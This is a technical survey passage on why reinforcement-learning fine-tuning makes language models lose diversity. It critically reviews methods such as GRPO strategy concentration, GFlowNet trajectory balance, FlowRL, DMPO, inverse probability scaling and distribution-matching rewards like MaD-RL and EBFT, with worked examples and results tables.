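Models can also lose variety in their solution methods. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied training runs in which accuracy rises for a while and then drops abruptly in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They observed this pattern in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO plus a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty.

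A strategy here is a group of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. Let U(y) be the gradient of log π(y). If the product U(y₁)·U(y₂) is positive, a small update that makes response y₁ more likely also makes y₂ more likely. Two responses belong to the same strategy if this product is positive and they react similarly to updates on other responses. On problems from MATH-500, pairs of responses that used the same recognisable solution method had much larger products than pairs that used different methods.

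One of their theorems states that, with a very small learning rate and long responses, the three algorithms are likely to put nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy while accuracy stays above 0 and below 1. Another gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy on a test set, and this minimum grows with the accuracy. They conclude that training eventually removes strategies that accuracy depends on.

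The conclusion that concentration and falling accuracy must occur together is less certain than the two theorems suggest. A model with one reliable solution to every question would have perfect accuracy and almost no variety. The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't establish how concentrated a model can become before its accuracy falls. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, because they show the two occurring together.

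Another theorem is that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can always prevent concentration. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of β, the best strategy gets nearly all the probability. This is the exponential effect that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, applied to strategies.

A pass-or-fail reward can produce a very narrow optimum when the model can't separate good and bad uses of the same method, which is a form of misspecification. Suppose one method is right 90% of the time, another is right 80% of the time, and β is 0.01. If the model can only make each method more or less common as a whole, and a method's reward is its success rate, the optimum multiplies the odds of using the first over the second by about 22,000. If the model can also remove the wrong answers within each method, the optimum multiplies those odds by only 0.9/0.8, or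 1.125.

To detect the problem early, Huang, Xu and Li compute the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) on each group of responses:

MEI = ‖v₁ + … + v_G‖² / ( ‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_G‖² )

Each v is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the scores that enter the softmax. The index is about 1 when the responses are unrelated and reaches the group size G when all the gradients are identical. The alarm threshold of 1.013 comes from models that had not yet undergone this training. The index crossed this threshold early in a GRPO run, well before accuracy fell.

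To counter this concentration, Mesh Learning uses another language model to propose several solution methods for each training problem. The model being trained then attempts the problem with each method, and an extra term in the objective prevents any one method from dominating. Accuracy improved over strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. Some of the gain could come from the other model's suggestions, which add information that ordinary GRPO doesn't have, although the trained model works without them at test time.

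### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are mostly compatible, since several causes can act in the same training run. Experiments that change one part of training at a time could show how much each cause contributes.

| Suspected cause | Observation that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Changing only the divergence, with the same target, restores variety | Forward KL or an α-divergence with low α |
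| A narrow target | Exact samples from the target are as narrow as the tuned model's | Change the rewards, as MARA does |
| Misspecification | Supervised training on many exact target samples still loses variety | A more flexible model, or a divergence that favours coverage |
| The path of training | A model first trained at a larger β keeps more variety | Lower β gradually |
| Accumulated noise | Larger batches help, and repeated runs favour different answers | Baselines, lower learning rates or CKL |

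When the base model succeeds often enough, a developer can draw exact samples from the target by rejection sampling. Comparing these samples with the tuned model's answers would directly test whether the tuned model concentrates on a few answers because the target does.

Repeating a run with new random seeds would help show whether noise causes the concentration. A narrow target should make the model concentrate on the same answers in every run. In pure self-distillation, each answer's probability stays roughly constant when averaged over runs, so an answer that starts with a 10% share should come to dominate in about one run in ten.

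The small experiments show that some causes of concentration aren't necessary. Dymetman's models collapsed without any sampling noise, and Huang and colleagues' self-distilled models lost entropy without a KL penalty or any difference in reward. In the Lean experiments, changing α while keeping the same filtered target changed the balance between coverage and precision, so the choice of divergence also matters, at least over 200 training steps.

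Researchers disagree most about which target to aim for. Kruszewski and colleagues regard the base model's proportions among correct answers as diversity worth preserving, while GX-Chen and colleagues regard them as a bias that training should remove. In the four-answer example, filtering and CKL both keep the 6:3:1 split, and MARA replaces it with an even one. An even split suits molecule design, where chemists want many different candidates. It is less suitable if the correct answers that the base model produces more often are better in some other way, such as having clearer explanations.

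Fixing one cause of concentration can leave another in place. In the bigram experiment, MARA would give all nine valid sequences equal probability in the target, but a bigram model that never produces an invalid sequence could still produce only three of the nine. Larger batches would not help either, because the gradients were already exact.

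## Losses that make probability proportional to reward

MARA evens out a target by changing the rewards. Other researchers have changed the training loss instead. They use generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) applies GFlowNets to language models and traces the idea to scientific discovery, where researchers want many different high-reward candidates.

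### Trajectory balance

The name GFlowNet comes from picturing probability as flowing water. An amount Z enters at the empty text and divides at each step according to the model's next-token probabilities. Training adjusts the model until the amount that reaches each finished text y equals its unnormalised score P(y). A molecule can often be assembled in several orders, so a GFlowNet for molecules also needs probabilities for undoing each step. A language model writes from left to right, so only one route leads to each text, and the amount that reaches it is Z π(y).

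The trajectory-balance loss takes the logarithms of Z π(y) and P(y) and squares the gap between them. Ẑ is an estimate of Z that the model learns during training:

loss(y) = ( log Ẑ + log π(y) − log P(y) )²

If this loss is zero for every text, then π(y) = P(y)/Ẑ. The model's probabilities sum to one, so Ẑ must equal Z, the sum of all the scores, and π must be the target. The scores have to be positive because log 0 is infinite, so the loss works with a tilted target but not with a filtered one, which gives some texts a score of zero.

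Training can use texts from any source that gives every possible text a positive probability, because an average of squares is zero only if every square with positive weight is zero. For example, if the rare correct answer in the drifted four-answer model has fallen to a probability of 0.0001, the model's own batches will seldom contain it, but a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples, can put it in every batch. With the tilted target at β = 0.5, that answer's gap is −6.8, which is large but manageable. Importance-weighted forward KL would also require the probability that the buffer supplied that answer.

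If no setting of the model reproduces the target, however, the source of the texts does matter, because it determines which gaps count most.

When the texts come from the current model, the average gradient is

2 Σ π(y) ( log Ẑ + log π(y) − log P(y) ) ∇ log π(y) = 2 ∇ KL(π‖p)

The terms log Ẑ and log Z drop out because a constant doesn't change the average step. (The formula treats the sampled texts as fixed, as training code does.) With on-policy samples and a tilted target, trajectory balance therefore moves the model in the same average direction as reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

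The learned Ẑ acts as a baseline. For a given model, the best value of log Ẑ is log Z − KL(π‖p), which makes the average gap zero. Trajectory balance can still differ from RLHF in its noise and its use of old samples, but it doesn't replace reverse KL with a divergence that favours coverage.

### Reasoning and infilling as inference

Hu and colleagues studied distributions that a language model can score but can't easily sample from. Suppose we have a question and its answer and want a chain of reasoning that connects them. The base model can compute the probability of question, chain and answer together. But sampling a chain one token at a time requires the probability that each partial chain will end in the right answer, and computing that means summing over all its continuations. Filling in a missing sentence is difficult for the same reason.

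They used a variant called subtrajectory balance, which compares different stopping points in the same text. If the score for stopping after eight tokens is twice the score for stopping after five, the model should be twice as likely to produce the longer version. Z cancels in these comparisons, so there is no Ẑ to learn. A ten-token text provides 55 comparisons. Training texts came from the current model, from a version with a different sampling temperature, and from a replay buffer.

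In a simple test, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to produce valid numbers, but some still appeared far more often than others. Once every output is valid and earns the same reward, the average policy gradient is zero, so training does not even out their frequencies.

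In the infilling task, GPT-2 Large wrote the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, given the other four. GPT-4 rated the resulting stories 3.4 out of 5 for coherence after GFlowNet training, compared with 2.7 after supervised training and 4.3 for the original stories.

The largest gains were in arithmetic. GPT-J had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that accepted only two at a time. It trained on problems with three or four numbers:

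| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to flaws in the reward, which was the base model's probability. PPO found high-scoring sequences that weren't valid calculator calls. A sampler that matches the whole distribution produces such sequences only in proportion to their reward. But the GFlowNet's replay buffer also started with 50 worked solutions, while ordinary PPO learns only from its own samples. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the extra data.

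GFlowNet training can lose its advantage over supervised training when there is more labelled data. When GPT-J was trained to classify sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy with ten labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised training. With fifty examples, GFlowNet training reached 87.7% and supervised training 89.7%.

### FlowRL

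*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning. Its target is the base model tilted by reward, with β = 1/15 in this report's notation, and a small network predicts log Z from the prompt. The paper also proves the link to reverse KL.

Two problems led them to change the loss. The log-probability of an 8,000-token response is a sum of 8,000 terms, which made the gradients explode, so they divided log π(y) and log a(y) by the response's length. The samples also came from slightly older versions of the model, so they multiplied the loss by a clipped importance weight.

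Dividing by length changes the target. With |y| for the number of tokens, the loss is now zero when

π(y) = a(y) exp( |y| × ( r(y)/β − log Ẑ ) )

Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of two correct answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 200, and wrong answers share the rest. The ordinary tilted distribution keeps the two correct answers equally likely. The new target gives the shorter one 0.39 and the longer one 0.61, because the increase is the same for each token and the longer answer has more tokens.

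A response's reward also depends on the other responses sampled with it. Zhu and colleagues sample eight responses, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the standard deviation. A correct response then has a reward of about 2.6 if the other seven are wrong, but only about 0.4 if just one of them is wrong. Because the same response can have different rewards, no model can bring every loss to zero.

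In the FlowRL paper's experiments, FlowRL had the highest average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter version, FlowRL reached 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. The gains were uneven, and on the AMC 2023 competition the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5%, below GRPO's 64.5%. FlowRL also did best on all three coding benchmarks, with a Codeforces rating of 1,549 compared with 1,314 for GRPO.

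GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of 16 solutions to each AIME problem. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, which scored highest among the other methods. This suggests that FlowRL's solutions use more varied approaches, but it doesn't show that the model solves more problems. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, FlowRL led GRPO by 4.7 points in average accuracy and 4.0 points in pass@16, so its advantage didn't grow with more attempts.

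Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching a distribution instead of maximising reward. But the original loss has the same average gradient as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, so other differences from GRPO are at least as plausible as explanations, such as the division by length, the learned baseline and the penalty strength. Removing the importance weight lowered average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO. This drop is surprisingly large, since clipping keeps the weight near 1, and it shows that the results depend heavily on details outside the basic theory.

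### DMPO

*Beyond Mode Collapse* points out that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL. The paper's own method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), aims to approximate forward KL by comparing two distributions over a group of G sampled responses:

pᵢ = exp(r(yᵢ)/α) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ)/α)

qᵢ = exp(φ(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(yⱼ))

Here α is a temperature, unrelated to the α-divergence, and φ is the response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)², weighted by λ, to the GRPO loss. Normalising within the group avoids estimating Z.

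The derivative of forward KL with respect to φ(yᵢ) is qᵢ − pᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1. The stated reason for using squared error instead is that the forward-KL gradient contains p/q, which can grow without limit, but q comes from a softmax, whose derivative contains a factor of q that cancels the denominator. Squared error keeps the factor of q, so it gives the weakest push to the responses whose probabilities most need to rise. If two responses should each have probability 0.5 but have 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL pushes the second one up with a strength of 0.49 and squared error with a strength of about 0.01.

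Such lopsided groups are rare in practice, because averaging over tokens keeps the q values close together. Because of this averaging, matching q to p also doesn't make the probabilities of whole responses proportional to exp(r/α), contrary to the paper's claim. Two responses of 100 and 200 tokens, each with an average token probability of 0.9, have equal q values, but the shorter one is about 38,000 times as likely.

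The target is also often impossible to reach. At the main setting of α = 1/15, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's should have an average token probability 4.5 times as high. If the worse response averages 0.8 per token, the better one can average at most 1, which is only 1.25 times as high. The matching term then keeps pushing the model toward the better response, much like a second reward.

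The main experiments used ten kinds of graph problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The success rate is the share of valid solutions. The quality ratio compares each solution with a conventional solver's and counts invalid ones as zero.

| Problems | Method | Success rate | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown as images | GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| Shown as images | DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |
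| Given as text | GRPO | 83.4% | 40.1% |
| Given as text | DMPO | 83.3% | 43.9% |

Dividing quality by success gives a rough measure of how good the valid solutions are. For images, it is 0.69 for GRPO and 0.70 for DMPO, so most of the gain comes from producing more valid solutions. For text, it is 0.48 for GRPO and 0.53 for DMPO, which fits the claim that DMPO keeps searching for better solutions. DMPO averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

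DMPO also beat GRPO on the image problems when each had 16 attempts, with a quality ratio of 58.3% against 51.9%. The gains are sensitive to tuning, though. Changing α from 1/15 to 1/20 lowered DMPO's single-attempt quality ratio from 43.1% to 38.2%, about the same as GRPO's. Replacing squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6%. The paper reports no run with forward KL itself.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

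*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces collapse to a factor in the policy gradient. If each outcome has its own softmax score and training follows the exact gradient, two outcomes i and j drift apart at the rate

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ

where A is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. An outcome's probability multiplies its own update, which is why the common answer pulled ahead in the four-answer example.

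Inverse probability scaling removes this factor by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which the gradient treats as a constant. An outcome's score then changes at the rate rᵢ − πᵢR, where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. This is zero for every outcome only when πᵢ = rᵢ/R, so probability becomes proportional to reward. With a reward of 1 for each of the three correct answers, the updates for the drifted model are:

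- Wrong answer: −0.30
- Common correct answer: −1.40
- Less common correct answer: +0.76
- Rare correct answer: +0.94

These updates equal 3 × (target − π), where the target gives each correct answer a probability of one third. The method is therefore the distributional policy gradient of Parshakova and colleagues, with the reward as the unnormalised score. It minimises forward KL to a target that does not include the base model, although a KL penalty can add it.

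When probability is proportional to reward, essays with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 get nearly equal probability, while a tilted target at β = 0.01 favours the first by a factor of 22,000. But low-reward outcomes can get most of the probability if there are enough of them. Ten outcomes with a reward of 1 get only 9% of the probability if 1,000 others have a reward of 0.1.

An outcome here is the final result, such as a graph or a molecule, rather than the text that describes it. Ten rewordings of one solution therefore share the probability assigned to that solution, which avoids a weakness of MARA. However, the method can't preserve different ways of reaching the same result, and it needs a program that recognises when two results are the same.

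### Does expected reward itself cause collapse?

The paper claims that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the optimisation algorithm or regularisation, and even when rewards are equal. But if every possible outcome has the same reward, every A in the paper's own equation is zero and the probabilities don't change, so collapse is not inevitable in that case. This is consistent with the uneven numbers that PPO left in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

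If some outcomes are wrong, the probabilities of equally good correct answers diverge, but more slowly as errors disappear. In the four-answer example, the common answer's share of the correct answers rises only from 89% at 99% accuracy to about 96% at 99.9% accuracy, and reaching 99.9% accuracy takes about nine times as long as reaching 99%. The paper's prediction of exponential growth assumes that the difference between the updates is constant, but it isn't constant here.

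This drift also depends on the algorithm, since the ideal update that Huang and colleagues describe raises the same expected reward without it. A KL penalty changes the optimum itself, so it does more than delay collapse.

The paper's clearest demonstration uses a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always ended at the first endpoint, while inverse probability scaling kept visiting both. If all 42 paths were equally likely, the first endpoint would get 83% of the visits, so the number of paths explains part of the imbalance but not the near-total loss of the second endpoint.

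The method also did well on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid answers. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, it found 43.9% of the valid causal graphs, 90.0% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 60.7% of the valid logical expressions. GRPO found 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5%, respectively. This test favours the method because the benchmark and the method's target both weight every valid answer equally. In molecule design, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict score threshold within 10,000 evaluations, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method.

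### Answers the model doesn't sample

DMPO and inverse probability scaling both rely on small groups of the model's own samples. A group of eight from the drifted model has a 43% chance of containing neither of the two less common correct answers. DMPO then has no information about the missing answers. If a model always gives the same answer, all eight responses are identical, so p and q are both uniform and the loss is zero.

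A learned Ẑ doesn't solve this problem. In the β = 0.5 example, the common answer has an unnormalised score of 2.22, while Z is 4.19. If a model always gives the common answer and its learned Ẑ is 2.22, the trajectory-balance loss is zero on all its own samples.

Inverse probability scaling estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. An outcome that appears once in eight samples gets a probability of 1/8, even if its true probability is one in a million. Each correct outcome that appears receives the same total credit, so its average credit is proportional to its chance of appearing at least once. For the drifted model, the three correct answers get credit in the ratio 1 to 0.49 to 0.15. This is much better than the ratio of 1 to 0.10 to 0.025 under an ordinary reward, but the exact method would give all three equal credit.

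Larger groups should improve these estimates, but the results on causal graphs did not improve steadily with group size. With the estimated probability kept at 0.2 or above, the model found 43.9% of the valid graphs with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

DMPO also has difficulty with hard problems, because a group of samples may contain no valid solution. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight contain none. When all eight rewards are equal, GRPO's reward term has no effect, but DMPO's matching term still trains the model to make its wrong answers equally likely. *Beyond Mode Collapse* acknowledges that a group without a valid solution can't lead the model to the best one, and suggests replaying earlier samples. Replay helps only if the model or another source has already found a solution.

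### Comparisons with GRPO

*Beyond Mode Collapse* and the paper on inverse probability scaling tested both FlowRL and GRPO. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

| Test | Source | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 32B model | Zhu and colleagues | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7B model | Zhu and colleagues | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7B mathematics model | *Beyond Mode Collapse* | 42.5% | 40.2% |
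| Graph problems shown as images, quality ratio | *Beyond Mode Collapse* | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Valid causal graphs found | *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Valid 3D structures found | *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Valid logical expressions found | *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* | 9.5% | 10.7% |

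FlowRL's large advantage did not reappear in either paper. Both research groups were promoting their own methods, so they had less reason to tune FlowRL carefully, and they used different base models and training data. Still, FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks, where a method that preserved variety should have had an advantage. The favourable results for DMPO and inverse probability scaling come from the groups that developed them, so those methods also need testing by other groups.

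## Matching proportions across many outputs

A fixed reward for each text doesn't directly express a preference for writing about men and women equally often, because that preference concerns m, the share of biographies that are about women. Suppose a biography of a woman earns reward r₁ and a biography of a man earns r₂. The average reward is m r₁ + (1 − m) r₂, which is linear in m. It is highest at 0% or 100%, or the same for every share if the two rewards are equal, so no pair of rewards makes 50% the single best share.

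A KL penalty bends this line, so a fixed reward can lead to a share in between. The exponential-family target works this way. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 2.53 raised the share of women from 7.4% to 50%. But the coefficient needed to reach a given share depends on the base model. If the base model already wrote about women 20% of the time, the same coefficient would give 76%. A developer can either solve for the right coefficient before training or use a reward that changes as the model's proportions change.

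### Balancing biographies

Khalifa and colleagues solved for the coefficients first. They started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies and set requirements on gender, on four professions at once, and on gender within a single profession.

| Requirement | Before | Requested | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
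| Four professions at once: science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Four professions at once: business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Four professions at once: sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Only athletes, half of them women | 17.5% athletes, 7.4% women | 100%, 50% | 92.9%, 31.9% |
| Only scientists, half of them women | 1.2% scientists, 7.4% women | 100%, 50% | 74.7%, 28.8% |

Every share moved toward its target, but those that needed to change a lot ended well short. The loose stopping rule for the coefficients explains at most 10 percentage points of each gap. The share of scientists was 20 points off its target, so training must also have fallen short of the target distribution.

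The formula for the KL divergence from the base model needed to reach a chosen validity also gives the minimum needed to reach a chosen share. Moving from 7.4% women to 50% requires at least 0.65, and moving to the 36.7% that the model reached requires at least 0.35. The actual divergence is higher if training also changes how the model writes about women or men. Writing only about scientists requires much more, at least 4.4.

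Khalifa and colleagues compared the diversity of their method's outputs with that of reinforcement learning in 17 other experiments. In these, every text had to pass a test, which could serve as the reward. Their method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty met the requirements slightly more often, but in one experiment the resulting model wrote the same sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. The comparison doesn't cover the biographies, where the requirement is an average, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning no reward to maximise.

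### Penalising the gap

In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) call a model calibrated when the averages of chosen features equal their required values. They look for the calibrated model with the lowest KL divergence from the base model and propose two ways to approximate it.

The first, CGM-reward, estimates the coefficients from base-model samples and then runs ordinary reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The second, CGM-relax, needs no coefficients. For a single feature φ with required average t, it minimises

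( Σ π(y) φ(y) − t )² + λ KL(π‖a)

where λ sets how much the KL divergence counts. In the biography example, the ideal model would write about women 39.5% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 48.8% at λ = 0.01.

The squared gap acts as a reward of 2(t − m) for each biography of a woman. With a target t of 50%, this reward is +0.85 when the share m is 7.4%, zero when it is 50% and −0.2 when it is 60%. Training therefore stops raising the share once it reaches the target, whereas a fixed reward would keep raising it unless the penalty counteracted it.

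CGM-relax also handled more requirements in simulations, up to 1,000 at once, while CGM-reward broke down above 30. With many requirements, it may be impossible to reweight a finite set of base-model samples so that every average matches its target, in which case the coefficients don't exist. Smith and colleagues report large reductions in calibration error for proteins, images and text, with models of up to nine billion parameters.

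### MaD-RL

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, extend the idea to any attribute with a fixed list of values, such as the language of an answer, and train for correct answers at the same time. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A classifier assigns each response to a category.
3. The algorithm counts the categories to estimate the model's current proportions.
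4. Each response gets a reward that compares its category's current share P with the target share P\*.
5. The algorithm adds this to the reward for correctness and makes a GRPO update.

The reward in step 4 is the negative derivative of a chosen divergence with respect to P, plus a constant that makes the reward zero when P equals P\*. For both directions of KL and for Jensen–Shannon, this gives the pseudo-rewards of Go and colleagues up to constants and scale, but with category shares in place of text probabilities. A program can estimate those shares by counting, so computing the reward requires neither Z nor the base model's probabilities.

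Suppose the target gives five languages 20% each, and a group of 16 responses contains ten in English, three in Chinese, two in Spanish, one in Hindi and none in French.

| Divergence | Reward | English | Chinese | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (half the squared distance) | P\* − P | −0.43 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Forward KL | P\*/P − 1 | −0.68 | +0.07 | +0.60 | +2.20 |
| Reverse KL | log(P\*/P) | −1.14 | +0.06 | +0.47 | +1.16 |
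| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log( (P\* + P)/(2P) ) | −0.21 | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.37 |

The L2 reward for a rare language can't exceed its target share of 0.2, while the other rewards can keep growing as the language gets rarer. None of these rewards can reinforce French because the group contains no French responses.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. The model initially wrote almost everything in English or Python, so they first fine-tuned it on examples in every language. They then used two targets, a uniform distribution and one that excluded two languages (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and split the probability equally among the other three. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the second target and the range of accuracies across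 both targets.

| Problems | Divergence, L2 reward | Divergence, reverse-KL reward | Accuracy with MaD-RL | Accuracy, correctness reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0218 | 0.0064 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.0291 | 0.0065 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 0.0949 | 0.0059 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

If the three permitted programming languages were evenly balanced, a divergence of 0.0949 would mean that about 25% of programs were still in Python or C++, and a divergence of 0.0059 would mean that about 2% were. Training on correctness alone moved the model away from an even mixture, toward Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests.

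Reverse KL fitted best in five of the six combinations of problem set and target. But in a simpler task, where the model only had to name one of five equally correct options, forward KL fitted best on every measure. The weight on correctness also affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence did. The evidence against L2 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

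Accuracy is lower partly because the targets force the model to use languages in which it is weaker. Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't fully separate this effect from changes in skill, because the model chooses which language to use for each problem.

In some runs, a requested language also fell below 2% of responses. At 2%, 72% of groups of 16 responses contain none in that language. When every response in a group is in the same language, they all get the same distributional reward. GRPO cancels rewards that are equal across a group, so no training signal restores the missing languages.

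### Sampling a stated distribution

The prompt can also specify the target distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%.

The first approach considered was to give a whole group of samples one score for how well it matched the target. The model learns nothing from this under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each sample's score and so leaves zero when all the scores are identical. Splitting the samples into subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores provided a training signal but didn't lower the typical error on most of the training distributions.

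Their solution, the witness advantage, is twice the L2 reward, except that it leaves out the sample being scored when estimating how often the model produces an outcome. Counting that sample slightly favors outcomes that are already common. For a target split of 20% and 80% and groups of 16, the average update would be zero when the rarer outcome's share is 15.7% with the sample included, or 17.9% with it left out. Subtracting the group average causes the remaining error, which shrinks as groups grow. Arabi and colleagues used groups of 64, where the average update would be zero at 19.5%.

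The evaluation used 100 distributions from five families that were absent from training. Excess error is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | Excess error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
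| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training was better at fitting both the training distributions and distributions from the same families with new parameters, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The witness advantage avoided that damage here, but it removed only 36% of the excess error on the new families.

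A second experiment used survey answers from different countries and draws of coloured balls from urns. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on held-out prompts of these two kinds, and 61% to 72% on a new task about the book preferences of demographic groups. This time the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

Arabi and colleagues describe the original problem as a gap between what models can state and what they can sample. This description fits the type of distribution and its parameters, which the untrained model usually identified correctly. But when the model was asked to list the probabilities, its typical list had a total variation distance of 0.71 from the target, so it couldn't reliably state the full distribution either.

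### Matching the features of reference text

Categories are too coarse for goals such as making generated code resemble good code. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) replace them with thousands of numbers, called features, taken from inside a frozen copy of the model. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), trains the model to produce text whose average features match those of reference text.

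For each prompt, the model writes several short continuations, and the frozen copy turns each into a feature vector φ. If y is the reference continuation, a generated continuation ŷ gets the reward

2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the other generated continuations)

The first term favours continuations that resemble the reference, and the second penalises those that resemble the rest of the group. If φ recorded only a text's category, averaging this reward over many references would give exactly the witness advantage. EBFT therefore applies the same correction to a much richer description of the text, without needing a verifier or a list of categories.

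Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming questions with reference solutions. They compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. Cross-entropy is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigns higher probability to held-out reference solutions.

| Training | Accuracy, most likely answer | Pass@16 | Cross-entropy |
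|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but moved it away from the reference solutions, while EBFT improved accuracy and moved the model closer to them. EBFT also beat supervised training on raw code without tests, where pass@1 rose from 46.7% to 52.4%.

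Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. Jelassi and colleagues prove that EBFT's loss identifies the true distribution if the features are rich enough, and they conjecture that theirs are nearly rich enough. In their experiments, they also rescale the features and normalise only the first term of the reward, so the update no longer exactly follows the loss in the theorem. The results are better evidence that EBFT works for code and translation than that it reproduces the reference distribution. Each EBFT update also takes longer than a supervised training update, and the experiments used continuations of only eight tokens.

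### Gender, race and sentiment by occupation

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to write a special steering token before its answer, with one token for each value of the attribute, such as male or female. The model computes the steering tokens' probabilities in a single step, so training can calculate their forward KL from the target exactly, without counting samples.

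A second loss trains the model to write text that matches the token. It uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that scores good and bad responses individually instead of in pairs. Each good example combines a token with a matching answer, and the good examples contain each attribute in its target proportion.

The tests covered 39 occupations in Britain and the United States. The "real" targets follow official employment statistics, and the "even" targets give every value the same share. The table shows the average gap between each share and its target for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

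| Training | Gender, UK, real | Gender, UK, even | Race, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.405 |
| Supervised | 0.144 | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.162 |
| DPO | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.364 |
| Steering tokens | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.111 | 0.114 |

A model that always named the same one of the five racial categories would have an error of 0.32, so the untrained model gave almost no variety within an occupation. The error of 0.5 after DPO means that the model always gave the same gender for a given occupation.

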